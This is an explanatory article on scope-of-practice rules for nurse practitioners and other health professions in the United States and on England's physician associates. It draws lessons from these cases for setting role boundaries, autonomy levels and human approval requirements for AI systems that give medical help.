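# Role boundaries for AI systems and the lessons of scope-of-practice conflicts in the health professions

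## What a scope of practice is and what a role boundary consists of

A scope of practice is the set of tasks that members of a profession may lawfully perform, and the conditions attached to those tasks. In the United States, state legislatures set these limits by statute and licensing boards add detail by rule. The health professions have fought over them for decades, mostly over how much of a physician's work other clinicians may do and how closely a physician must supervise them. Similar questions now arise about what AI systems that give medical or legal help may do, for whom, and how much a human must be involved.

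A patient has used the same blood-pressure tablets for two years, the readings are steady, and the supply is running out. Renewing the prescription is a routine task. A physician can do it, and so can a nurse practitioner (NP), a nurse with graduate training who diagnoses, treats and prescribes, but the terms for NPs depend on the state.

In Massachusetts, a newly certified nurse practitioner (NP) prescribes under guidelines agreed with a supervisor, whose name goes on the prescription. The supervisor may be a physician or another NP who already practises independently. After at least two years of supervised practice, the NP can prescribe without a supervisor under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 80E*.

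Guidance from the Arkansas State Board of Nursing requires a nurse practitioner (NP) who prescribes to keep a collaborative practice agreement on file, signed by a physician whose training fits the NP's specialty. Written protocols list the kinds of drug the NP may prescribe, and for anything else the NP must first get a specific order from the physician. The board's form, *Collaborative Practice Agreement* (2024), allows the physician to be available by telephone or online. If the agreement lapses, the board inactivates the NP's authority to prescribe. An NP with 6,240 hours of practice under such an agreement can apply for a certificate to practice without one, which is renewable every three years under the board's rule on the *Full Independent Practice Credentialing Committee* (2026).

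Under the Florida Senate's *Chapter 464 Nursing* (2026), an NP by default works within a supervisory protocol kept on site, which allows the NP to "monitor and manage patients with stable chronic diseases." An NP may register to practise without the protocol, but only in primary care, after completing 3,000 hours under a physician in the past five years and graduate coursework in diagnosis and pharmacology, and with a clean disciplinary record. The Florida Board of Nursing's *HB 607 Passes Legislature* defines primary care to include treating chronic illness, so an NP with this registration could renew the blood-pressure tablets without the protocol. The same renewal in a cardiology practice would probably still need it.

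### Licences, reserved acts, titles and delegation

The American Medical Association (AMA), which campaigns against independent practice by other professions, defines scope of practice in terms of what a licensed person may do. A licence is the state's permission for one individual to practise. Florida, for example, grants a nursing licence to applicants who have finished an approved course, passed an examination and cleared a criminal records check. The scope belongs to the whole profession and applies to each licence holder.

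Two prohibitions protect the arrangement. A reserved act is a task that the law allows only named professions to perform, such as prescribing a drug. A protected title, such as "nurse" or "physician", is one that only licence holders may use. In Florida, practising nursing without a licence is a third-degree felony, while calling oneself a nurse without one is a first-degree misdemeanour. The title rule also covers any action that would lead the public to think a person holds the licence.

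Delegation lets a licence holder pass a task to someone who could not otherwise do it. A registered nurse in Florida may delegate a task to a nursing assistant or home health aide whom the nurse judges competent, if the task meets seven criteria. It must be within the nurse's own scope, recur often in routine care, follow an established sequence of steps, vary little between patients and have a predictable outcome. It must also not inherently involve ongoing assessment or clinical judgment, and it must not endanger the patient. These criteria are much like those for work suited to automation. Renewing a steady prescription seems to meet several of them, but it may fail the one on judgment, because somebody has to notice that the patient has begun another drug or feels faint on standing. A registered nurse could not delegate the renewal anyway, because registered nurses have no power to prescribe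 and the task is therefore outside their own scope.

### Writing a scope by profession or by act

Most American practice acts describe a profession and then forbid outsiders to practise it. Florida defines professional nursing as acts "requiring substantial specialized knowledge, judgment, and nursing skill", followed by a broad list from observation and assessment to health teaching. Such a definition covers new tasks without amendment, but it leaves the profession's boundaries unclear because two professions' descriptions can include the same act, and because anyone does much of what nurses do, such as comforting the ill.

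Ontario starts by identifying hazardous acts. Its *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* lists 14 "controlled acts" that nobody may perform while providing health care unless their profession's own statute authorises it or an authorised member has delegated the act to them. The province's regulator of respiratory therapists explains in *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts* that these acts pose a significant risk of harm. They include setting a fracture, giving an injection, cutting below the skin, managing labour, and prescribing or dispensing a drug. The first on the list consists entirely of communication: telling a person that a particular disease is causing their symptoms, where the person will foreseeably rely on it. The most recent, treating serious mental disorders by psychotherapy, took effect at the end of 2017.

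Ontario can authorize several professions to perform the same controlled act, so it can widen one profession's role without redefining another's. The Act exempts emergencies, students under supervision and some care within a household. A separate section restricts treatment and advice that carry a risk of harm, even when no controlled act is involved. In the case of the blood-pressure tablets, a Florida lawyer would read the definition of nursing and the conditions on advanced practice, whereas an Ontario lawyer would start from the eighth controlled act and check which professions may perform it.

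### Full, reduced and restricted practice

*State Practice Environment*, from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, which lobbies for the independence of nurse practitioners (NPs), sorts the states into three groups. In full practice states, all NPs may assess, diagnose, treat and prescribe under the sole authority of the nursing board. In reduced practice states, the law requires a career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider for at least one element of the work, or limits the setting. In restricted practice states, the law requires career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider.

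Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, used Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida to represent the three groups, then proposed applying the same models to medical AI. They describe collaborating NPs as near-equals of the physician, and supervised NPs as subordinates whose authority the physician delegates. They wrongly report that Arkansas agreements cannot cover controlled substances. The rule they cite governs "registered nurse practitioners", a separate licence category. On the state's form for advanced practice nurses, the physician initials the categories of controlled substance that the NP may prescribe.

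None of the three states has changed group since. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 states and Washington, D.C., as full practice, 12 states as reduced and 11 as restricted. Arkansas has made smaller changes. It created its route to independence in 2021 and opened it to clinical nurse specialists in 2023, according to the state's nurse practitioner association, ANPA. A 2025 bill, the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1244*, would have cut the 6,240 hours to 2,000 but died in committee that May.

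The labels are a poor guide to whether an NP can do this task alone. An experienced NP can renew blood-pressure tablets alone in all three states, and Florida, the "restricted" state, requires the least prior practice. Its 3,000 hours amount to about a year and a half of full-time work, compared with two years in Massachusetts and three in Arkansas. Florida keeps its label because NPs outside primary care remain under supervision however long they practise. In Arkansas a separate committee controls the certificate, whereas AANP's top category requires the nursing board to have exclusive authority. The classification still has consequences. A speaker for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, NCSBN (2026), said that a federal rural health programme awards states points according to their colour on AANP's map.

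### Jurisdiction and its settlements

Nurse practitioners in these states have similar training, so differences in skill cannot explain much of the difference in law. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a kind of problem, and that a new technology or a social change can bring a jurisdiction that had looked secure back into dispute.

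Such a contest can end in several ways besides complete control by one profession. Under subordination, one occupation does the work at another's direction, and Abbott's standard case was nursing under medicine. A division of labour puts each profession in charge of its own part of the field. Under advisory control, a profession leaves the work to others but keeps a right to interpret or modify what they do. Abbott also described settlements in which one profession keeps control of the underlying knowledge while others practise, and settlements in which professions divide the clients instead of the tasks.

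Florida's supervisory protocol is almost pure subordination, and its primary care exception is a division of labour by field. The Arkansas agreement falls between subordination and advisory control, since the physician agrees the protocols and answers questions but does not direct each decision. Abbott's scheme therefore makes finer distinctions than the usual choice between "independent" and "supervised". A later review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, points out that the theory can show where a contest is likely but gives no way to predict who wins. The theory also doesn't fit software exactly, because the claims to jurisdiction come from the companies that sell an AI system, the hospitals that install it and the professions whose work it affects, rather than from the system itself.

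### The five parts of a role boundary

A role boundary is the limit on what a person or an AI system may do. A complete description of one specifies five things: the act, the people served, the setting, the degree of independence, and who is accountable for the result. Massachusetts, Arkansas and Florida all allow a nurse practitioner to renew the tablets, but their rules differ, mostly on setting and independence.

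The table lists the five parts for an NP registered for autonomous practice in Florida and for an imagined AI system of the general kind that Utah has allowed on a trial basis.

| Part | Autonomous NP in Florida | AI system that renews prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Prescribes, orders tests and manages treatment; performs no surgery beyond subcutaneous procedures | Renews a listed blood-pressure drug at the same dose; never starts a drug or changes a dose |
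| People served | Patients in family medicine, general paediatrics and general internal medicine | Adults with steady readings and no recent heart attack |
| Setting | Primary care, including admitting those patients to a facility and managing their care there | One clinic's renewal service, with access to that clinic's records |
| Independence | No supervising physician and no protocol; renews the registration every two years | Issues routine renewals alone; sends every other case to a physician before acting |
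| Who answers | The NP, who carries liability cover, reports serious injuries within 15 days and faces the board's discipline | The clinic, the physician or the developer, as law and contract provide |

The second row is based on Morrell and colleagues, who suggest that a physician might let a product treat basic hypertension by itself but become more involved when the patient has recently had a heart attack. Florida's statute can use the word "stable" to describe disease without giving a number because a trained nurse will interpret it. Whoever deploys the AI system must either set a threshold or decide to trust the model's reading of the record, with no licensing examination to support that decision.

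The last row is the hardest to fill in. Florida requires an autonomous NP to prove that they have liability coverage of at least $100,000 per claim, and the board knows whom to discipline. For an AI product working without a physician, Morrell and colleagues expect liability to fall on the developer and the institution that deploys it, though they found little relevant case law.

Even a complete boundary can fail in practice. The American Osteopathic Association, a physicians' body with a stake in the argument, reported in *Study finds majority of Florida's independent nurse practitioners practicing outside their scope* (2026) that more than half of the state's autonomous nurse practitioners were working beyond the primary care limit. The finding, from a study in *Family Practice*, concerns where these nurses practise and is not evidence that their patients were harmed.

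### Independence as a design choice

The Florida NP who registers after 3,000 hours gains a new permission but is no more skilled than the day before. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the corresponding argument for AI agents, which are software systems that use AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A highly capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step.

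They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention and depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, yet it may run all day unsupervised. Another might have a browser, a code editor and file access but still stop constantly for feedback.

To show that autonomy can vary by itself, Feng and colleagues fix the model, the tools, the computer and the request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. They then describe five versions of the agent, each named for the role of the *user*:

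- Operator: the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report, and carries out nothing without the user's say-so.
- Collaborator: the two draft a plan and divide the work. The user can edit what the agent produces or take over its part at any moment.
- Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work, asking the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking control directly.
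- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
- Observer: the agent finishes the report alone. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The argument is sound but limited, and Feng and colleagues concede that capability still influences how much autonomy is sensible. Their proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement in stages until the agent reaches a set success rate. The help it needs determines its autonomy level. An agent that fails alone because it is weak can therefore get the same level as a strong one whose developers built it to stop and ask, even though a regulator would want to distinguish them.

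The scheme has a larger gap when applied to a profession, because it does not require the user to be qualified. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a prescription renewal service is the patient. If the system prepares the prescription and waits for the patient to press "confirm", the user is acting as approver even though no clinician has reviewed anything. Scope-of-practice law concerns independence from a *qualified* person, which is why Arkansas specifies the collaborating physician's training and Massachusetts sets minimum qualifications for supervisors. A boundary for an AI prescriber would have to specify the approver's qualifications as well as when approval is required.

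## How American health professions contest and move the limits

Rules such as Arkansas's 6,240-hour requirement and Florida's primary care limit come from political disputes, most of which follow a similar course. A profession that wants more authority finds a legislator to sponsor a bill. The profession that already has that authority opposes it, both sides testify about safety and access, and the bill either fails or passes with conditions. Courts, federal agencies, insurers and employers can change how much the new authority matters in practice.

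### From one training programme to 27 states

Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started the first nurse practitioner training programme at the University of Colorado in 1965. It prepared nurses to give routine care to children in places with few doctors. Its graduates were soon doing more than the law allowed, because most nursing statutes left diagnosis and treatment to physicians. In 1971 Idaho became the first state to recognise diagnosis and treatment as part of a specially trained nurse's work. Its statute required the medical and nursing boards to write the rules together, so physicians kept a say in what these nurses could do.

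Other states followed unevenly over five decades, and sources differ on how many now allow full practice. New York and Kansas brought the total to 26 in April 2022, according to the nursing magazine Daily Nurse, and Becker's counted 27 in July 2026. When Wisconsin's governor signed a law on independent practice in August 2025, the Wisconsin Nurses Association announced the 29th full practice state, probably including Washington, D.C. in its count. Two months later, AANP's *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025) still classed Wisconsin as "reduced practice" because the law would not take effect until September 2026.

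### How Wisconsin reached a settlement

The Wisconsin law came after two vetoes. It covers advanced practice nurses, meaning NPs, nurse-midwives, nurse anaesthetists and clinical nurse specialists. The bill that reached Governor Tony Evers in 2022 would have let most of them practise without physician collaboration after 3,840 hours in the role, and midwives from the start. According to *Wisconsin’s Gov. Evers vetoes APRN independent-practice bill*, O'Reilly's account for the AMA, the Wisconsin Medical Society called on physicians to lobby for a veto and the AMA spread the appeal. Evers vetoed the bill. His veto message cited the differences in education and training, and physicians' objections that legislators had left unresolved.

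The governor vetoed another version of the bill in 2024 and signed a third in 2025. The third version added a longer supervised period, limits on pain treatment, and a ban on titles that could lead patients to mistake a nurse for a physician (Reynolds, 2026, *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians, but Medicare billing may still require*). The medical society then dropped its opposition and took a neutral position. Its policy advocate told lawmakers that they and the governor had "listened to the concerns that physician groups brought forward."

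To practise independently, a Wisconsin nurse now needs 3,840 hours as a registered nurse and another 3,840 in the advanced role with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months. The nurse must also carry malpractice insurance, pay into a state fund for injured patients and get the nursing board's approval. Those who treat pain with invasive techniques must still work with a pain physician unless they practise in a hospital or hold hospital privileges. Midwives who deliver babies outside a hospital must file an emergency transfer plan.

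None of this binds the organisations that pay or employ the nurses. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, covers an NP's services only when the NP collaborates with a physician. One law firm that Reynolds cites could not tell whether Medicare would accept Wisconsin's new arrangement. An NP could therefore have the state's permission to practise alone but be unable to bill Medicare for doing so. Hospitals may also still require the NPs they employ to have a collaborative agreement.

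Federal money can also push a state towards change. Livanos (2026), in *APRN Legislative Updates*, a talk for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, reports that New Jersey promised to enact full practice authority in return for funds from a $50 billion rural health programme. The state risks losing the money if it doesn't do so by the end of 2027. It had suspended its requirement that NPs have physician agreements from the start of the pandemic in 2020 until April 2026. Bills introduced that year would have ended the requirement after 24 months or 2,400 hours, but the law that Governor Mikie Sherrill signed requires 5,000 hours and applies only in primary care and behavioural health. NPs in other fields still need an agreement, so the law may not fulfil New Jersey's promise.

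Opponents also introduce bills. In Missouri, while a Senate committee was hearing an NP independence bill, its chairman filed another that would require a physician to remain actively involved with every patient. Livanos calls such proposals "retaliatory", which reflects the council's support for full practice. Other bills would stop nurses with doctorates from introducing themselves as "doctor", or move the regulation of advanced practice nurses to a medical board.

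### The physicians' case and the nurses' reply

In an AMA survey, 86% of state and specialty medical associations put scope of practice at the top of their legislative priorities for 2024. The AMA also says it helped defeat more than 100 bills in 2023, according to *How scope creep is pushing beyond primary care* (Henry, 2024). The AMA calls it "scope creep" when professions return to the legislature every year to ask for a little more.

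The AMA campaign's central argument is about training. In an interview with Berg (2023), *What doctors want patients to know about scope of practice*, Scott Ferguson, a radiologist on the AMA's board, accepts that nurse practitioners are valuable members of a team but insists that "a physician should always be at the top of that team." He also says, in the campaign's best-known line, that "it's easier to pass legislation than it is to go to medical school."

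Michael Suk, then chair-elect of the AMA's board, estimated in Zarefsky (2024), *Setting record straight on scope of practice and team-based care*, that physicians accumulate 12,000 to 16,000 hours of patient care in training, six to eight times the roughly 2,000 hours for physician assistants. O'Reilly puts physicians' clinical training at 20 times that of "nondoctors", which by Suk's figures for physicians would leave the others only 600 to 800 hours. The ratio evidently depends on which profession the AMA has in mind. Neither comparison includes what a nurse learns at work before or after graduate school, or shows how many hours a particular task needs. Someone renewing a steady blood-pressure prescription may need far fewer than someone working out why a patient has collapsed.

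A more specific objection is to the quality of NP schools. I.M. Matters' *Déjà vu all over again for American health care?* (2024), a commentary in the magazine of the American College of Physicians, argues that many programmes leave students to find their own clinical teachers and that nobody enforces a common standard. It compares them with the poor medical schools that Abraham Flexner exposed in 1910. If training has worsened, favourable studies of earlier NPs may be weak evidence about recent graduates. This is a serious argument, but it supports stricter accreditation of the schools more directly than it supports a lifelong contract with a physician. A contract also does little for a badly trained nurse who rarely consults the physician.

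The AMA also cites individual deaths. Henry recounts the case of Richard Curbelo, who died during a colonoscopy in Michigan after a nurse anaesthetist, with no anaesthesiologist present, could not replace a breathing tube. The case shows how care can fail, but determining which arrangement is safer would require comparing death rates under both.

On access, Ferguson says that NPs and other non-physicians "don't go to the rural areas" and that the AMA's maps show them practising in the same places as physicians. Teresa Camp-Rogers, an emergency physician whom Berg also interviewed, points out that Mississippi requires physician collaboration yet has three of the ten American cities with the highest concentrations of NPs. AANP replies that studies find NPs more likely to work in rural and underserved areas in full practice states, and that good care does not require contracts with physicians.

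The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most NPs could work near physicians even if a somewhat larger share of them chose rural practice where the law allowed independence. The AMA's maps show where NPs are, but a legislator needs to know how many would move or stay if the law changed. The Mississippi figure does not answer that question either, because it compares cities and leaves out the state's rural areas. It does show that a restrictive law need not keep NPs out of a state.

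### Boards made up of incumbents

A legislature that wants expert regulation usually appoints members of the profession to the licensing board. Those members may then have to decide whether their competitors can enter the market. Collaborative agreements create a related problem, because a nurse cannot practise until a physician consents. For the *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update*, Phillips (2026) surveyed nursing boards and associations across the country. Nine states reported significant obstacles to completing a required supervised period, including high fees charged by collaborating physicians and, in rural areas, the absence of any physician to ask.

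In March 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff paper titled *Competition and the Regulation of Advanced Practice Nurses*. The paper urged state legislators to be cautious about limiting what these nurses may do and how independently they may work. It warned that even well-meant rules could impose "unnecessary, unintended, or overbroad restrictions on competition" and deprive patients of the benefits of competition. The paper was only advisory and left states free to restrict nurses for safety reasons, but it pressed them to count the loss of competition as a drawback.

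The American Society of Anesthesiologists described the Federal Trade Commission's involvement in state legislation as a growing concern and complained about its letters to medical boards and lawmakers (ASA, 2014). The agency's staff continued to write such letters. In 2016, at a state senator's invitation, they commented on the likely competitive effects of a West Virginia bill to put certain advanced practice nurses under the state medical board's authority (FTC, 2016).

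A dispute about teeth whitening produced the leading court decision on boards of this kind, the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less, some at mall kiosks. Dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers.

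Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The other two were a hygienist chosen by hygienists and a consumer appointed by the governor. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in the period had earned substantial fees from teeth whitening. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and manufacturers to stop, many of them with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also suggested that mall operators consider expelling the whitening kiosks. Non-dentists then stopped offering the service. The state's dental statute did not mention whitening, and the board never made a formal rule on it. An independent commission would have had to review such a rule.

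The FTC filed a complaint in 2010. The FTC rejected the board's safety argument, citing extensive evidence that whitening by non-dentists is safe, and ordered the letters to stop. The board argued that it was an arm of the state and therefore immune from federal antitrust law, which generally does not apply to a state's own policies.

The Court ruled six to three against the board. A board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has immunity only if it acts under a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must come from outside the market, examine the substance of decisions as well as the procedure, and have the power to veto or change them. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. He wrote that professionals may confuse their own interests with the public's and may themselves find the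 two hard to separate.

Justice Alito dissented, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas. He argued that the board was immune because North Carolina had created it as a state agency. He noted that states had put practitioners on medical and dental boards before Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, in 1890, and that the 1943 precedent establishing the immunity had protected a California raisin scheme that could not take effect without the growers' approval. He also warned that states might have to change the membership of their boards without knowing what change would be enough, and that a dental board staffed by accountants would be less self-interested but would know little about dentistry.

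The decision has a limited effect on the NP dispute because state legislation remains exempt from antitrust law. A legislature can still require a collaborative agreement, even if physicians' lobbying is the only reason for it. The ruling matters most when a board goes beyond its statute, as the dentists did when they claimed a task that the legislature had never assigned to them.

### The veterans' health service overrides the states

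A federal employer can bypass state scope-of-practice laws for its own staff. In May 2016 the Department of Veterans Affairs proposed to let all four kinds of advanced practice nurse work without physician supervision in its facilities, whatever state law required. Its final rule, published that December (Federal Register, 2016), covered nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and clinical nurse specialists but not nurse anaesthetists. State limits on prescribing controlled substances continued to apply.

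The proposal drew 223,296 comments, of which 104,256 opposed independence for nurse anaesthetists and 9,613 specifically supported it. Another 45,915 supported advanced practice nurses in general. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had set up a website that supplied the wording for opponents. The department dismissed these comments as lacking substance and "akin to votes in a ballot box", and noted that an agency may not decide a rule by counting comments.

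The anaesthesiologists still got the outcome they wanted. The department said it had no shortage of anaesthesia care serious enough to limit veterans' access. It employed 940 physician anaesthesiologists and 937 nurse anaesthetists. It expressly denied that the nurses were unable to practise independently, and it agreed with commenters who cited research finding the nurses' care equally safe with or without supervision. In interviews with chiefs of staff at its hospitals, 14 comments had described a lack of anaesthesia support as a barrier to care, but the department judged this evidence insufficient and asked for further comment.

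The Department of Veterans Affairs drew the boundary according to how badly it needed each group of staff, after accepting that the groups on both sides were competent. The record does not show whether lobbying changed its decision. AACN's *VA Ruling on APRN Practice* (2016), from the association of American nursing colleges, welcomed the rule and asked the department to include nurse anaesthetists.

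### Five other disputes

Nurse anaesthetists and midwives have had their own contests in the states, and so have professions outside nursing.

| Claimant | Task | Incumbent | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anaesthetists | Giving anaesthesia without physician supervision | Anaesthesiologists | Differs by state; New Mexico authorised independent practice in 2025, as Phillips reports. Medicare requires supervision unless a state's governor opts out |
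| Nurse-midwives | Attending births without a physician agreement | Obstetricians and other physicians | Wisconsin requires supervised hours, and a transfer plan for births outside hospital; Virginia lets an independent midwife take the physician's place in the agreement |
| Pharmacists | Giving vaccines; starting or adjusting drugs | Physicians | Usually an agreement with a physician or a state protocol for listed services; Idaho also allows prescribing for some minor conditions |
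| Optometrists | Laser surgery on the eye | Ophthalmologists | Oklahoma has allowed some procedures since 1998; most states still reserve them for physicians |
| Psychologists | Prescribing psychiatric drugs | Psychiatrists | New Mexico was the first state to allow it, in 2002, after extra training and a supervised period; a small number of states have followed |

In all of these cases, the incumbent kept the task and the claimant gained a share of it, often with a list, a protocol or a period of supervision attached. That left the same parties with something to argue about in the next session. Ferguson, who has testified against laser surgery by optometrists, told Berg that optometrists first ask to remove foreign bodies from the eye, then to prescribe drugs or give injections, and then to operate with a laser. He sees this as a strategy for performing surgery without going to medical school.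 But the sequence would be the same if legislators widened a role only after the previous step had caused no visible trouble, so one cannot tell from the order which explanation is right.

### Bargaining power or measured risk

Advocates of wider scope often say that the conditions in these settlements depend more on what incumbents could win in bargaining than on any measured danger to patients. The required hours are the clearest test of this claim, because nurse practitioners qualify through national certification and new graduates differ little from state to state.

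The hours that states require of new NPs do not appear to come from measuring when a new NP becomes safe, because figures set that way should be fairly close together. Phillips lists 750 hours in Colorado, 1,040 in South Dakota, 2,080 in Minnesota, 3,600 in New York, 5,400 in Virginia and 6,240 in Arkansas. Becker's counts 27 full practice states, and 16 of them are missing from Phillips's list because they require no such period. Many of the figures are simply working time. Minnesota's 2,080 hours equal one year of 40-hour weeks, and South Dakota's 1,040 equal half a year.

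The figures also change quickly during negotiation. A 2026 Utah bill first required 6,000 hours of experience as a registered nurse for an NP license, as the state's licensing review office had recommended. According to Livanos, legislators cut this to 2,000 hours and then to none within one session. New Jersey's figure rose from 2,400 to 5,000 hours. Wisconsin added a second block of 3,840 hours, and the medical society withdrew its opposition.

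This variation is good evidence that the hours do not rest on a common measurement of risk, but weaker evidence that bargaining power explains them. Legislators who are unsure how much supervision a new NP needs might reasonably choose different margins of safety, which would also make the hours vary. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the hours with the strength of the medical and nursing lobbies in each state. Wisconsin comes closest to direct evidence of bargaining, because the concessions and the change in the medical society's position are both on record.

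Distance limits look similar. Missouri used to cap the road distance between a nurse and the collaborating physician, with a higher cap in areas short of health professionals. Patients there are no safer when the physician is further away. The state allowed the greater distance because there were fewer physicians nearby.

Limits on which drugs NPs may prescribe vary in how closely they match a recognisable hazard. Until 2025, New Mexico required NPs to submit a list of the drugs they would prescribe, a requirement left over from supervision even though the state already let them practise independently. Oklahoma's new route to independent prescribing matches a hazard more closely, because it covers controlled substances in Schedules III to V but excludes Schedule II, which contains the prescription drugs with the highest potential for abuse, such as oxycodone. The 6,240 hours that a nurse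 must complete first are harder to connect to any particular danger.

Some of Wisconsin's conditions also have a plausible basis in risk. An injection near the spine can cause serious injury, and a hospital that grants privileges can check who is competent to give one. A home birth can become an emergency within minutes, and a transfer plan deals directly with that risk. Both rules address a specific act or setting and the harm that might follow, whereas the hours requirement applies equally to a nurse who will renew blood-pressure tablets and one who will manage patients with several serious illnesses.

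## The British physician associate: a role expanded first and defined later

American legislators mostly argued over nurses' powers before granting them, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England hired physician associates (PAs) for two decades before anyone tried to define their role nationally. PAs assess and treat patients under a doctor's supervision but are not doctors. Most have a science degree and a two-year postgraduate qualification. Doctors usually spend five years on a medical degree and two on a foundation programme, and specialists train for another three to eight. PAs may not prescribe drugs or order X-rays.

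PAs began working in the NHS in 2002, according to *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025), the government-commissioned inquiry that led to the narrowing of the role. The first PAs in England had trained in the United States. In 2006 the health department and two of the medical royal colleges, which set standards for doctors, issued a competency framework for PAs, but employers still decided which tasks to give them.

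In June 2015 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised 1,000 PAs for general practice, which then had fewer than 20. Central funding helped the number pass 2,000 full-time equivalents in June 2024. The number of PAs in hospitals rose from about 100 in 2015 to more than 1,600 in March 2025. Anaesthesia associates (AAs), who help give anaesthesia under a consultant's supervision, were introduced in 2004 and remained rare, numbering 120.

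An NHS workforce plan in 2023 proposed a fivefold expansion of the two roles. Doctors were already competing hard for training posts, with 3,522 applicants for 542 places in anaesthesia in 2024. Newspapers also reported the deaths of several patients whom PAs had seen. In November 2024 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng, a professor who had trained as a doctor, to find out whether the roles were safe and effective.

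### What Leng's team gathered

Researchers at King's College London searched the published literature, and an open call brought in hospital audits and unpublished work. From 608 records, Leng's team kept 24 as core quantitative studies. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, looked for mentions of associates in coroners' Prevention of Future Deaths notices, which warn of risks that could cause more deaths. Hospitals supplied five years of data on "never events", serious mistakes that proper precautions should prevent.

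In all, 8,558 NHS staff completed a survey. The Patients Association ran focus groups and interviews with 31 patients, 23 of whom had seen a PA. Leng's team also spoke privately with bereaved families.

None of the studies randomised patients, whereas researchers have tested nurse practitioners in randomised trials. In general practice, the safety evidence consisted of two published studies from before the pandemic, one unpublished study and the coroners' notices. Assessors in one published study judged PAs' consultation records appropriate more often than GPs', but in the other, PAs' consultations scored lower on safety. Only one coroner's notice mentioned a PA in general practice. Studies of effectiveness mostly found no difference in prescriptions, referrals or repeat visits, but none followed patients over the longer term.

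Hospital research came mainly from emergency departments, with little from wards and none from mental health trusts. In a 2020 study by Halter and colleagues, assessors rated PAs' examinations and treatment plans as acceptable but less appropriate than those of doctors in their second year after medical school. The study could reliably detect only a change of 50% or more in the share of patients who came back within a week, so it could have missed a smaller but serious difference. Coroners' notices named hospital PAs more often than their numbers would predict, but their rate of never events did not differ significantly from that of resident doctors (doctors still in training).

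No safety research on AAs had been published. Hospital audits suggested that AAs performed about as well as anaesthetists, but the audits were small, came mostly from hospitals that had pioneered the role, and did not adjust for AAs' easier cases.

Leng found no compelling case in the general practice research that PAs were either safe or unsafe, and she found the hospital studies inconclusive. Even good results would not have shown that a PA could replace a doctor, because doctors supervised the PAs in these studies.

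Staff who answered the survey disagreed widely about the role. Among PAs, 84% thought their organisation had defined it clearly, compared with 5% of resident doctors. In general practice, 98% of PAs thought it appropriate for PAs to diagnose illness, but only 29% of doctors who had worked with them agreed. In hospitals the figures were 94% and 14%. The respondents chose to take part during a bitter dispute, so their answers are better evidence of confusion and mistrust than of danger to patients.

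### Patients who thought they had seen a doctor

The bereaved families told Leng that confusion between PAs and doctors had been an important factor in their relatives' deaths. They said they would have sought more help if they had known that nobody had consulted a doctor. Their account describes one way a title can cause harm, since people who believe a doctor has already examined them have less reason to ask for a second opinion. It cannot show how often this happened, or whether a doctor would have made the right diagnosis.

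Other evidence supports what the families said about confusion. Patients in several studies were satisfied with their PA and assumed that the PA was a doctor. Some took "physician associate" to mean someone senior. The NHS had called PAs "physician assistants" until 2014, so Leng's best-known recommendation was to restore the original name.

### Eighteen recommendations on weak evidence

Leng found no convincing case for either abolishing the roles or leaving them unchanged. She also chose not to wait for better studies, arguing that workforce problems were too urgent. She relied instead on the views of patients and staff, differences in training, and the NHS's need for workers. The table lists her 18 recommendations, some grouped, beside the problems she described. The General Medical Council (GMC), named in the table, regulates doctors and began regulating associates in December 2024.

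| Recommendation | Problem Leng described |
|---|---|
| Rename PAs "physician assistants" | Patients mistook them for doctors |
| Rename AAs "physician assistants in anaesthesia" and keep them within the Royal College of Anaesthetists' interim scope | AAs and doctors disagreed about which tasks suited AAs |
| Certify both groups for added duties, possibly including prescribing | They had no standard training after qualifying, and patients had to wait for prescriptions |
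| Create an "advanced" grade in both roles | Neither had a career structure |
| Let PAs see undifferentiated patients only under national protocols | PAs' training was weaker in diagnosis |
| Require two years in hospital before work in general practice or mental health | PAs could change field without retraining, and mental health patients often have complex needs |
| Give each PA a named doctor as line manager, within a clearly led team | Doctors were unsure who answered for PAs' work |
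| Introduce national clothing, badges and lanyards | Employers identified PAs inconsistently |
| Set up a permanent faculty for each role | Professional leaders had no single, consistent voice |
| Expand AA numbers only together with the Royal College of Anaesthetists | The shortage of anaesthetists once forecast now looked unlikely |
| Audit anaesthesia safety nationally, and record staff group in safety reports | Existing data could not support fair comparisons |
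| Have the GMC present its requirements for associates separately | Doctors feared that shared regulation blurred the roles |
| Train doctors to manage staff, and give them time for it | Many supervisors lacked both |
| Set up a working group on team models | The NHS had expanded the PA role without a service model |

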